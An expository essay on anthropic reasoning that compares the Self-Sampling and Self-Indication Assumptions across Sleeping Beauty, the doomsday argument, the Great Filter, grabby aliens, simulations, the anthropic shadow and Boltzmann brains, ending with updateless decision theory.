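# Which anthropic reasoning principle should advanced AI use, and does it matter for safety?

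## Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists in a particular place at a particular time. (The term is unrelated to the AI company Anthropic.) It begins with a selection effect, which Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, compares to fishing with a net that cannot hold small fish. A catch of only large fish is then little evidence that the pond has no small ones. Similarly, every observer lives somewhere that observers can live, so finding life on one's own planet is little evidence of how common life is.

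Philosophers mostly accept this, but they disagree about how to turn it into probabilities, and especially about whether one's own existence is evidence that many other observers exist. The dispute is about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. The two main rules are the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). An AI system that had to reason about its own place in the world would need one of these rules or a way to reason without them.

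### Sleeping Beauty

The two rules give different answers to a puzzle that *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought into the philosophical journals. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first waking. Beauty knows all of this. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

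One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty, who knew she would wake, learns nothing new when she does. The other is 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of all wakings would follow heads.

Elga defends 1/3 with an argument that does not depend on repeating the experiment. The three possible wakings are Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, nothing in her experience would favour one day over the other, so the two tails wakings must be equally probable. Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever the coin does, so they might as well toss it that night. Her confidence in heads would then be 1/2, as for any fair coin that has yet to be tossed, so the two Monday wakings are equally probable too. Since all three probabilities are equal and sum to 1,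 each is 1/3.

Halfers, who defend the answer 1/2, must reject the second step. If Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 and splits the rest evenly, each of the two tails wakings gets 1/4. When she learns that it is Monday, she drops the Tuesday possibility and rescales, so her probability for heads rises to 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. The philosopher David Lewis accepted this result. "Double halfers" reject it and keep heads at 1/2 before and after the news, which requires giving up the standard way of updating on evidence.

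The thirder position also has an awkward consequence. On Sunday Beauty gives heads 1/2 while knowing that on Monday she will give it 1/3, without having learned anything about the coin in between. This violates the Reflection Principle, under which people who know what they will rationally believe later should already believe it now. Elga concludes that the principle is false. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, tries to show that the change is ordinary. In this version, Beauty has a lucid dream on both Monday and Tuesday mornings, whichever way the coin fell. While dreaming, she gives each of the four combinations of day and coin result a probability of 1/4. Then the researchers wake her, which rules out "Tuesday after heads" and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. A halfer must object either to the probabilities in the dream or to the elimination, and both are hard to dispute.

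Philosophers remain split on Sleeping Beauty. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions, though not every respondent saw every question. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 429 gave a view on Sleeping Beauty. Of these, 27.74% accepted or leaned towards one third and 18.65% one half, a ratio of about three to two, while a majority of 53.61% chose something else. Another 702 skipped the question or did not know the puzzle well enough to answer.

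### The rules as weights on possible worlds

Both rules begin with an ordinary probability for each way the world might be, drawn from physics, coin tosses and the like. Call this P(w) for a possible world w. Let n be the number of observers in w whose situation matches one's own in every respect one can detect. Let r be the number of observers in w who belong to one's reference class, the set from which one treats oneself as a random draw. The rules then adjust the probability of w as follows:

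SSA: weight of w = P(w) × n / r

SIA: weight of w = P(w) × n

Each world's new probability is its weight divided by the total weight. Both rules then divide that probability equally among the n positions one might occupy in that world. SSA gives more weight to worlds where people in one's situation make up a large *share* of the reference class, while SIA gives more weight to worlds with *many* such people, whatever else those worlds contain.

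Beauty is a single person at two times, so the formulas have to count wakings instead of people. (Bostrom likewise replaces SSA with a version for "observer-moments" later in *Anthropic Bias*.) If only her own wakings belong to the reference class, n and r are both 1 under heads and both 2 under tails. SSA then leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, while SIA doubles the weight of tails.

| | SSA | SIA |
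|---|---|---|
| Monday after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, once Beauty learns it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The SSA column depends on that narrow reference class. If the class also includes a million waking moments of other people, r becomes 1,000,001 under heads and 1,000,002 under tails. The weights are then almost exactly one to two, so SSA also gives 1/3. "SSA means halfing" is useful shorthand, but it assumes the narrow class.

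The name SIA also needs care because it has two uses. Bostrom introduced it as an addition to SSA: given that one exists, one should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Someone who holds both principles multiplies each world's weight by r under SIA and then by n/r under SSA, so r cancels and only n remains. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, sets out the algebra and shows that any reference class gives the same answer, so long as it includes everyone who could have made one's observations. Current usage treats the rule with n alone as a rival to SSA. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues for SIA in this sense. The arithmetic is identical, but the rival version does not use a reference class, which is much of its appeal.

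### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main case against SIA is a thought experiment in which physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence is evenly balanced, and the physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore about a trillion times more likely to be true. Neal points out that even if the experiment favored the smaller universe, the philosopher would still believe in the larger one, because the chance of fraud or a faulty instrument is far greater than one in a trillion.

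Carlsmith grants that this is a bad result but thinks SIA's supporters should consider accepting it. Part of the defence is that SIA counts only observers one might be. Suppose that on both theories the Earth sits at the exact centre of a finite sphere, and that the larger theory only adds distant observers who can see that they are not at the centre. SIA then favours neither theory, and the experiment has to decide between them. SSA, with all observers in the reference class, now strongly favours the *smaller* universe, because people on Earth make up a larger share of its population, so SSA also conflicts with the physicists in some version of the story.

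A second part of the defence is that nobody should be certain SIA is correct, so nobody should adopt its trillion-to-one odds as their actual beliefs. This is sensible advice, but it softens the conclusion without making SIA more plausible.

Carlsmith does not claim to answer one version of the objection. SIA favors more populous worlds without limit, so it implies certainty that the universe contains infinitely many observers in one's situation. Once every remaining candidate world has infinitely many such observers, n no longer distinguishes between them. If a coin toss determined whether God created an infinite batch of copies once or twice, SIA would give no clear probability for how the coin landed. Carlsmith notes that expected utility theory and population ethics have similar trouble with infinities, but that does not fix the problem for SIA.

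### Reference classes and unflipped coins

One problem with SSA is that its answer depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates one person in a white room and nine chimpanzees in a jungle; on tails, ten people in white rooms. Someone wakes in a white room. SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 if the reference class excludes chimpanzees, but 1/11 if it includes them, since on heads one would more probably have been a chimpanzee. Yet how one classifies chimpanzees seems irrelevant to the coin. SIA gives 1/11 either way.

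The obvious repair, admitting only observers who share one's exact evidence, makes the reference class too narrow. In a variant of the case, God creates ten people however the coin lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue; on tails, all ten get red. Finding oneself in red clearly favors tails by ten to one. But with the narrowest reference class, n/r equals 1 in both worlds, so the jacket provides no evidence about the coin. SSA needs a class wider than one's own situation, and no one has found a principle for deciding how much wider.

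According to Neal, Bostrom answers that choosing a reference class is like choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, where reasonable people may differ. Neal finds the comparison weak because a reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express beliefs about the world.

The second problem is that SSA can yield near certainty about the results of fair coin tosses that haven't happened yet. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, gives a series of such cases, some of them borrowed from Bostrom. In one, Adam is the first human, and God will toss twenty coins. Unless all twenty land heads, God will make Eve, and the couple's descendants will bring the total number of people to about ten billion. The chance of twenty heads is roughly one in a million. But if the coins land any other way, Adam's chance of being the first person is, under SSA, only about one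 in ten billion. SSA therefore gives odds of about 9,500 to 1 in favour of twenty heads. In another case, Adam and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, and SSA implies that they should be confident a deer will appear.

In one defense of SSA, Bostrom accepts Adam's confidence but denies that anything spooky follows from it. The probabilities are degrees of belief, and Adam's resolution does not make the deer appear. Adam is in a very unusual position, and sound methods sometimes mislead people in such positions. Adelstein responds that the objection is that Adam should not expect the deer in the first place, not that he might turn out to be wrong. That seems right, and Bostrom's reply does not answer it.

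Milan Ćirković suggests instead that Adam should expect the set-up to fail at some earlier, less improbable point, for instance by never having children. This helps in the deer case, but it helps less when the unlikely event is itself the most likely way for the future to contain few people. Adelstein imagines a world that faces few threats other than a device that will destroy it if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47, in which case someone who accepts SSA should expect a 47.

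Adelstein also claims that *every* alternative to SIA leads to this result. Compare a world of 100 billion people with a world of 100 quadrillion, and suppose someone learns that they are among the first 100 billion. This was certain in the small world but had a one-in-a-million chance in the large one, so it favours the small world by a million to one. Under SIA, the person's existence already favoured the large world by a million to one, so the two shifts cancel exactly. If a theory doesn't make a person's existence more likely in a larger population, it has nothing to cancel the shift towards the small world. This matters to Adelstein's defence of SIA because SIA can make people confident that an improbable *past* event produced a large population, much as present evidence makes historians confident that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, but it never makes them confident about how a coin that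 hasn't been tossed will land.

The argument is strong against SSA with a broad reference class, and against Lewis's version of halfing, which already has Beauty 2/3 confident that an untossed coin will land heads. But "every" is too strong, because the conclusion follows only if one updates on one's position in the usual way, and some philosophers refuse to. David Builes would stay indifferent between the two worlds both before and after learning that one is early. Adelstein objects that such a person could only gain confidence in the large world, since a late position would prove it and an early one would change nothing. That breaks the rule that nobody should expect evidence to shift their beliefs in a known direction. This is a serious problem, but a different one from expecting the deer.

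### Conditioning on everything one remembers

Neal tries to get the benefits of SIA without either assumption. Bayesians ordinarily condition on all of their evidence, and Neal applies this rule literally. The reasoner conditions on the proposition that someone in the universe has exactly the reasoner's memories, down to the name of a kindergarten teacher, but ignores the further fact that this someone is the reasoner. Neal calls this method full non-indexical conditioning, where "indexical" refers to words such as "I" and "now".

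In Sleeping Beauty, each waking has its own trivial details, such as a noise in the corridor or an itch. Let ε be the tiny chance that a given waking has exactly the details Beauty now experiences. The chance that these details occur at least once is ε under heads, where there is one waking, and very nearly 2ε under tails, where there are two. This makes tails about twice as probable as heads, so heads gets a probability of about 1/3.

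The method usually matches SIA and needs no reference class, but its results depend on the details of the case. If the two tails wakings were exactly identical, the experience would be equally likely under heads and tails, and the answer would return to 1/2. The method also fails to discriminate between theories in a universe so vast that every possible set of memories occurs somewhere, because the proposition is then certain and provides no evidence. Neal therefore limits the method to universes that probably do not contain two observers with exactly the same memories. Within that limit, Neal accepts the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning when two theories differ in how densely observers populate the universe, so the denser theory becomes more probable. Neal thinks the thought experiment supports no clear conclusion when the theories differ in the universe's size.

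Researchers in statistics and astronomy have since taken up a variant that Neal had mentioned only briefly. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, call it full indexical conditioning. Their reasoner, Alice, conditions on two things: that a person with exactly her memories exists, and that a random draw from the population of observers would pick her. The probability of her evidence is the product of the two:

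P(Alice exists and is the one drawn) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is the one drawn, given that she exists)

The first factor grows with the number of people who might have been Alice, while the second shrinks as the total population grows. Suppose Alice knows that she exists but knows nothing about life elsewhere, and her prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Under Neal's method, she becomes 99.9% sure that the chance exceeds one in a thousand. If the drawing step is included, she can rule out only values so low that the universe would probably contain no observers.

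The drawing step brings back the reference class, but Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class does no harm if the class is large enough for the question. Their example is a woman born in Wales who knows nothing about the populations of countries. If she treats herself as a draw from Wales and the United States together, her birth supports a high Welsh share of that total. If she widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, the formula changes, but the Welsh share of the whole is the British share of the whole multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, and her evidence bears on each of those fractions as before. A class that is too small does cause trouble. If it contains only Alice, drawing her is certain, so the second factor disappears and the result is Neal's method again, which favors universes with more observers.

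This works for estimating proportions when one's prior beliefs about the different proportions are independent, but it does not remove the need for a reference class in general. For any specific world with observers in it, the two factors multiply to n/r times a constant, which is the SSA weight again. Sleeping Beauty therefore still gets 1/2 if the class contains only her wakings and about 1/3 if it includes a million moments of other people's lives, though both classes cover every waking that could be hers. Brewer and colleagues note that an extra term enters when the priors are not independent, and they leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work. They also accept the consequences of SSA that Neal wanted to escape, including a mild form of the doomsday argument, which infers a shorter human future from one's early place in human history. They regard the odd conclusions that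 some people would draw as ordinary bad luck with data, as Bostrom does in his reply to Adam.

### Whether the probabilities have right answers

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, questions an assumption behind all these methods except Neal's. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has a belief that only appears to be self-locating. In each possible world, that person woke at one definite time, and facts about sleep make some times more likely than others. Uncertainty is *purely* self-locating when, for example, Dr Evil learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him, with the same experiences. He may know every physical fact about the world and still wonder which of the two he is. No physical process placed "him" in one body or the other, so there is no frequency or mechanism for his probabilities to match. Adlam concludes that he can rationally divide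 his probability between the two in any way that obeys the laws of probability.

If so, Elga's first step fails, since nothing requires Beauty to treat Monday and Tuesday as equally likely after tails. SSA's rule of treating oneself as equally likely to be anyone in the reference class loses its justification too. Adlam sets aside mixed cases like Beauty's but suggests in a footnote that the double halfers are right about them. On their view, the coin fixes the probability of heads at 1/2, and Beauty may divide the other half between the two days however she likes. Giving up SSA's rule has serious consequences. Bostrom wanted SSA largely because, in a big enough universe, somebody makes every possible observation, including misleading ones, so scientists need a reason to think their own are typical. Adlam accepts that we may have to give up some reasoning about multiverses and about whether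 we live in a simulation.

Adlam argues that betting does not supply the missing standard. Bostrom describes a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten red, and argues that each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue one, partly because ninety prisoners will win if they all bet on blue. Adlam replies that a figure defended this way reflects what the prisoners want from their bets, in this case as many winners as possible, and does not show what any of them should believe about which cell they are in.

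## What the rules imply about extinction, aliens and simulations

### The doomsday argument

If self-locating probabilities have right answers, a person's place in history is evidence about when human history will end. In the early 1980s, the physicist Brandon Carter formulated the doomsday argument for a short human future on this basis.

Someone alive today has a birth rank of roughly 100 billion. (The figure depends on who counts as human in prehistory. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* uses 110 billion, while Brewer and colleagues use about 50 billion.) Suppose the total number of humans, N, is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and both are equally likely before one considers one's rank. Exactly one person in each world has that rank, so n is 1 in both. If the reference class is all humans, r equals N, and SSA multiplies each world's probability by 1/N. This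 favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, giving it a probability of 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%.

SIA leaves both totals at 50%, because n is the same in each world. It multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000, and the evidence of an early rank divides them by 1,000. Full non-indexical conditioning also gives 50%, since someone with exactly these memories and this rank is equally likely to exist under either total. Full indexical conditioning adds the chance of drawing that person, which is 1/N, and so returns the smaller total to 99.9%.

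Allowing only two possible totals makes the argument look more alarming than it is. If one's prior for N is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, then under SSA the chance that the total exceeds m times one's own birth rank is 1/m. Someone with a birth rank of 100 billion should give a 50% chance to at least another 100 billion births, which would take nearly eight centuries at today's rate of about 130 million a year. But they should give only a one in a thousand chance to a total of more than 100 trillion humans.

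"Doom" here also means the end of the reference class, which could happen without a catastrophe if humanity's descendants became too different to count. Brewer and colleagues note that the same argument can be made for the whole genus *Homo*, where our birth rank is higher and the forecast is therefore longer. They also accept that the argument applies to the past. If Alice learned that she was the last human alive, the factor of 1/N would make a large *past* population less probable. They consider this correct but say that her knowledge of history would easily outweigh it.

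### Why SIA has its own doomsday argument

SIA avoids this argument but leads to another. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, applies it to the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads across the stars. There are a great many planets but no visible sign of such a civilisation, so at least one step in the process must be extremely improbable. If that step is behind us, for instance at the origin of life, few civilisations reach our stage. If it is ahead of us, many reach our stage and almost all of them then fail. SIA favours worlds with more observers in our situation, so it favours the possibility that the improbable step is still ahead.

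For example, imagine a trillion planets, of which only one produces a civilisation that spreads. On the early-filter theory, only that civilisation reaches our stage, while on the late-filter theory, a billion civilisations do. If the theories start out equally likely, SIA favours the late filter by a billion to one, and a civilisation like ours then has about a one-in-a-billion chance of spreading.

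In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace considers why SIA doesn't cancel this argument too. In the original version, the extra people in the larger world live later and have different birth ranks, so if we know our own rank, we can rule out being one of them. In the filter version, the extra civilisations are at our own stage, and we can't tell from anything we have observed which one we are.

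The other rules aren't very reassuring either. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), applies SIA, SSA and full non-indexical conditioning to the same model. Full non-indexical conditioning gives much the same results as SIA. According to Grace's summary in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, SSA raises the expected size of any future filter steps that separate stages within the reference class. If that class includes humanity's near descendants, the result is essentially the ordinary doomsday argument.

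A disaster can be part of the filter only if no visible civilisation follows it. An AI that destroyed its makers and then colonised the galaxy would be as visible as any other expanding civilisation, so Grace's argument gives no reason to expect that outcome.

The argument also has a gap concerning time. *SIA won't doom you* withdraws an earlier endorsement of Grace's reasoning because humans know roughly how old the galaxy is. SIA therefore favours worlds where many civilisations reached our stage at about the same time as we did, and those civilisations may not yet have had time to spread. To conclude that they will fail to spread, one must also assume that many others reached our stage much earlier and left no trace. That is plausible, since rocky planets formed billions of years before the Earth did, but it is an astronomical claim that does not follow from SIA.

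### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) treat time as central to the problem in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent other civilisations from arising there.

Hanson and colleagues start from the idea that humanity seems to have arrived early. If advanced life requires n "hard steps", each of which would typically take much longer than a planet's habitable lifetime, the chance of completing all of them within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. They take n = 6 as a middle estimate, based on the timing of events on Earth. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth then has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. Small stars burn for trillions of years, so unless their planets are unsuitable, more than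 99% of advanced life should appear after today.

Grabby aliens would explain this because once they have filled the universe, nobody new can arise and see an empty sky. Anyone who does see one must therefore have come early.

Hanson and colleagues use a second selection effect to estimate how fast the aliens expand. If the aliens spread slowly, we should see their territories as large patches in the sky. If they spread at close to the speed of light, their light arrives only shortly before they do, and they already control most places from which one could see them. Since we see no such patches, Hanson and colleagues conclude that the aliens spread fast. To estimate how often grabby civilisations appear, the researchers treat humanity's date as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin, which is effectively SSA. On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the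 universe, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

This conclusion depends heavily on the anthropic rule. Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, put broad priors on the uncertain quantities and updated them under each rule. Under SIA, many grabby civilisations will almost certainly exist in our future light cone, the part of space and time that a signal leaving Earth could reach. Under SSA with a reference class of civilisations that have not yet expanded, Cook is about 85% confident that there will be none, even though Hanson and colleagues implicitly used this same class.

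The reason is that a deadline only partly removes the puzzle of human earliness. If the universe fills up 20 billion years after the Big Bang, a long-lived planet can still have three times as long as Earth to complete the hard steps, which makes it 729 times as likely to succeed if there are six steps. SSA favors a simpler explanation that makes humanity typical: planets around long-lived stars cannot support advanced life. Anyone certain that these planets can support it should side with Hanson and colleagues. The disagreement therefore comes partly from the rule and partly from an open question in astronomy.

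SIA also suggests that humanity's survival would make little difference to how much of the universe is colonised. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* estimates that, under SIA, other civilisations will already have colonised 95% of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth arrives. They would eventually reach about 70% of the rest, so only around 1.5% of the reachable universe would stay empty without us.

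Other researchers have strongly criticised the hard steps, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) presents a model without them. The model assumes only that galaxies launch self-replicating machines at a constant rate, that the machines spread at a fixed speed, and that no launches happen before a certain date. If the machines spread at a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today, and near the speed of light, one per billion is enough.

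In Kipping's model, SSA gives little guidance about how full the universe is. Every present-day observer lives in an unfilled region, so finding oneself in one is equally unsurprising whether such regions are common or rare. For SIA, Kipping assumes that observers arise in proportion to λ, so their number is proportional to

λ × e^(−kλ)

where the second factor is the fraction of the universe still unfilled and k depends on the machines' speed and starting date. The number of observers is greatest when kλ = 1, at which point the universe is about 63% full.

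The 63% figure is the peak of SIA's weighting before one includes a prior for λ. If that prior is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, SIA makes every filled fraction from 0 to 100% equally likely, so it doesn't favor 63%. This is still a large change from the prior, which puts almost all its weight on a nearly empty or a nearly full universe. The result also depends on the assumption that worlds with more observers launch proportionally more machines.

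### The simulation argument

SIA's preference for crowded worlds becomes stronger still if computers can produce observers. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true:

- Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors.
- Almost none of the civilisations that could run such simulations choose to do so.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

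The argument assumes that a simulated person could be conscious. Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach technological maturity, q the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and s the average number of simulated histories that each of these runs. If every history contains about the same number of people, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

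pqs / (pqs + 1)

If p and q are each only 1% and s is a million, the share is 99%. A mature civilisation could probably make s far larger, so the share stays low only if p or q is almost zero.

Bostrom uses a "bland indifference principle" to get from this share to a belief about oneself. If a fraction x of the people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no other relevant information, you should be x confident that you are simulated too. SSA and SIA both include this step, because both divide a world's probability equally among the positions one might occupy in it. They differ in how much probability they give each world. Suppose two worlds start out equally likely, one where nobody ever runs simulations and one where simulated people outnumber the originals by a million to one. SSA, with only people like us in the reference class, leaves the two worlds equally likely,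 so the chance that we are simulated is about 50%. SIA favours the world with simulations by about a million to one, so we should be nearly certain that we are simulated.

Simulated observers undermine Grace's argument for a late filter. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that SIA has to count them as well. One civilisation that survives and fills many galaxies could simulate far more people in our situation than a billion doomed planets would contain. SIA therefore favours worlds in which at least one civilisation got through the filter. When Cook added simulations to the grabby aliens model, SIA no longer implied that civilisations like ours usually fail. This is only limited reassurance, because we would probably be living in a simulation that could end at any time.

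Adlam objects to the indifference principle on the same grounds as in the case of Dr Evil and his duplicate, arguing that a person can reasonably be confident either that they are simulated or that they are not. The objection doesn't dispute the claim about how many simulations exist, but without the indifference principle, that claim implies nothing about whether any particular person is simulated. A drawback of this position is that someone who knew that all but one in a trillion people with their experiences were simulated could still reasonably be sure of being the exception.

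The evidence about computing power has a separate problem. If we are living in a simulation, we have only seen computers inside it, and these may be a poor guide to what computers outside can do. Carlsmith distinguishes versions of the simulation argument that depend on such empirical assumptions from versions that don't, and argues that the latter are stronger.

### The anthropic shadow

Anthropic reasoning may also change how we should interpret the record of past disasters. Geologists estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions from the traces they leave. But nobody can find traces of a disaster that killed everyone who might have looked for them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that such records therefore systematically understate the frequency of disasters that destroy observers.

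*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the reasoning with an earlier toy model. The model assumes a 50% chance of a past catastrophe and a 10% chance that observers would exist today if it had happened. Of the histories that contain observers today, only 9% include the catastrophe (0.05 out of 0.55). Survivors who took that frequency as the catastrophe's probability would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

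Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, applied the same idea to events that would destroy the whole planet, such as a collapse of the vacuum. They argued that Earth's long survival does not show such events to be rare, because every observer lives somewhere that has survived. They instead used the ages of planets. If destruction were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, yet Earth formed relatively late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen at most once per billion years on average.

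Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record is biased in this way, as does the earlier essay *Against Anthropic Shadow*. In the toy model, the risk is known, but people who study the record are trying to estimate it, and for them survival is evidence that the risk was low.

Whether this evidence removes the shadow depends on the rule. Suppose the chance that a planet suffers a fatal disaster is either 10% or 90%, with both figures equally likely at first. There are many planets, so some will survive either way. Each has the same number of people before the danger and, if it survives, the same number again afterwards. Someone living afterwards should then reach these conclusions:

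| Rule | Probability that the risk is 10% |
|---|---|
| SIA | 90% |
| SSA, with everyone in the reference class | 84% |
| SSA, with only survivors in the reference class | 50% |

An outsider who watched one randomly chosen planet survive would also reach the first answer, so there is no shadow under SIA. The shadow persists in full only in the last row, where survivors make up the whole reference class whatever the risk, so they learn nothing about the risk from having survived. That result also requires many planets. If there were only one, the worlds in which it perished would contain no survivors and would drop out, so the answer would again be 90%.

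The same holds for disasters that people sometimes survive. Let p be the chance of a disaster in each period and s the chance of surviving one. The probability that a planet experiences k disasters in m periods, in a particular order, and still has people at the end is

p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k) × s^k

The last factor is the same for every value of p, so the best estimate of p is k/m, the observed frequency. This estimate changes only if one divides by the overall chance of survival, (1 − p + ps)^m, which removes the evidence that survival provides. Raising estimates of natural risk because of the anthropic shadow therefore requires a large universe and a reference class restricted to survivors, and it is hard to see why that class should exclude people who lived before the danger.

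### Boltzmann brains and infinite populations

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a finite number of observers, but the universe may contain infinitely many. In some models, it expands forever and eventually contains almost nothing but faint thermal radiation. Very rarely, random fluctuations in it would assemble a brain that has false memories of an ordinary life and dissolves after a moment. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. As *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) explains, ordinary observers can exist only during the relatively short age of stars, while Boltzmann brains have unlimited time to appear. An observer drawn at random from the whole population would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain.

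This conclusion undermines itself, because a Boltzmann brain's memories of physics are accidental, including its memories of the observations that supported the cosmological model. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this cognitive instability. Many cosmologists respond by rejecting models in which Boltzmann brains dominate.

SSA with a broad reference class gives some support for rejecting models in which Boltzmann brains dominate. Most Boltzmann brains would have chaotic experiences, so in these models orderly experiences like ours would be an extremely small share of the total. SIA ignores the chaotic brains and counts only those whose experiences match ours, so it favours models that produce more of these matching brains.

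Other researchers think the models are not at fault. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) compares the problem to the general problem of induction. Without some prior preference for orderly patterns, people would have to conclude that they were probably Boltzmann brains even in a universe that contained none. The paper proposes a universal prior, a probability distribution over all computable sequences of observations that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. With this prior, observers who knew that their universe was full of Boltzmann brains would still expect the next moment to resemble the last, so the number of such brains would be no reason to reject a cosmology.

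One view described in *Realism about the external world* (2026) goes further and denies that "Am I a Boltzmann brain?" is a proper question. On this view, a person is a state of information that many physical systems may represent, rather than any one of those systems, and the only thing to predict is what information comes next. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which develops this approach, cautions that the approach doesn't eliminate the problem for cosmology as a whole. It does show that the step from "most such observers are Boltzmann brains" to "I probably am one" requires a self-locating rule, which physics does not provide. Anyone who keeps SSA or SIA has such a rule and still has the problem.

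Infinity causes a more basic difficulty, because the share of an infinite population that belongs to a particular group depends on how one counts. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are even. If one lists two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but only a third are even. Cosmologists face the same ambiguity in eternal inflation, the theory that new regions of space form without end, and they call it the measure problem. They can count up to some cutoff and see what the proportions approach as the cutoff moves outwards, but different cutoffs can give different answers.

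Both rules break down if the universe is infinite. For SSA, n and r are both infinite, so n/r has no definite value. SIA cannot choose between theories that all give an infinite n, as in the case of God's infinite batches of copies. Grace's argument fails in the same way, since there are infinitely many civilisations at our stage whether the filter is early or late.

A natural fix is to count observers per unit of volume. Cook does something like this by working with a large but finite region, which restores SIA's preference for densely populated worlds. This is reasonable for a universe that looks much the same everywhere. In eternal inflation, however, space keeps growing, and the density depends on when and where one stops measuring. Neither SSA nor SIA determines when or where to stop.

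## Choosing actions without settling the probabilities

### The Anthropic Trilemma

Observers can be hard to count even when their number is finite, because if minds ran on computers, someone could copy a mind and later merge the copies into one. *The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) turns this into a method for winning the lottery. Someone who exists as a computer program buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and pauses the program before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies, wakes them for ten seconds so that they all see the result, and merges them again. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes the single original. What should this person expect to see on waking?

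If each copy counts as much as the original, winning is about a thousand times as likely as losing. One could accept this and conclude that people can use spare computing power to make themselves more likely to experience otherwise unlikely events. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the person should expect to have won when five seconds have passed, but to have lost when fifteen have passed. But anyone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen, so these expectations break the usual rule for combining probabilities. A more drastic response is to deny that anything makes tomorrow's version of a person "me" rather than somebody else, in which case people have no future experiences of their own to expect.

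One could also deny that extra copies add weight, but then, in a universe large enough to contain every possible experience, an orderly life would count for no more than a Boltzmann brain's hallucination. A programmer could evade this rule by showing the copies slightly different scenes and erasing the differences before merging them. Quantum mechanics avoids the puzzle because splitting a branch doesn't change its total weight, but Yudkowsky could not find a similar rule for computers.

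Wei Dai had been asking about copying and probability since 1997. In a comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Dai described spending a long time trying to make such probabilities work before deciding that agents who can copy and merge themselves should not use them to make decisions.

### Choosing a policy from the prior

Dai's alternative is updateless decision theory (UDT). A comment on *On the Anthropic Trilemma* (2011) explains the idea behind it: "Anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory", because nothing constrains a belief that never affects a choice.

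An ordinary agent updates on its evidence and then picks the act with the best expected result, but a UDT agent skips the updating. In Dai's version, the agent is a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. It considers many possible worlds, each a larger program that may run the agent's program in several places. For each possible output, the agent works out what would happen in all of these worlds if every copy that received the same input returned that output. It then weights the worlds by their prior probabilities and returns the output with the highest expected value. The agent doesn't need to work out which copy it is, because it is choosing for all of them.

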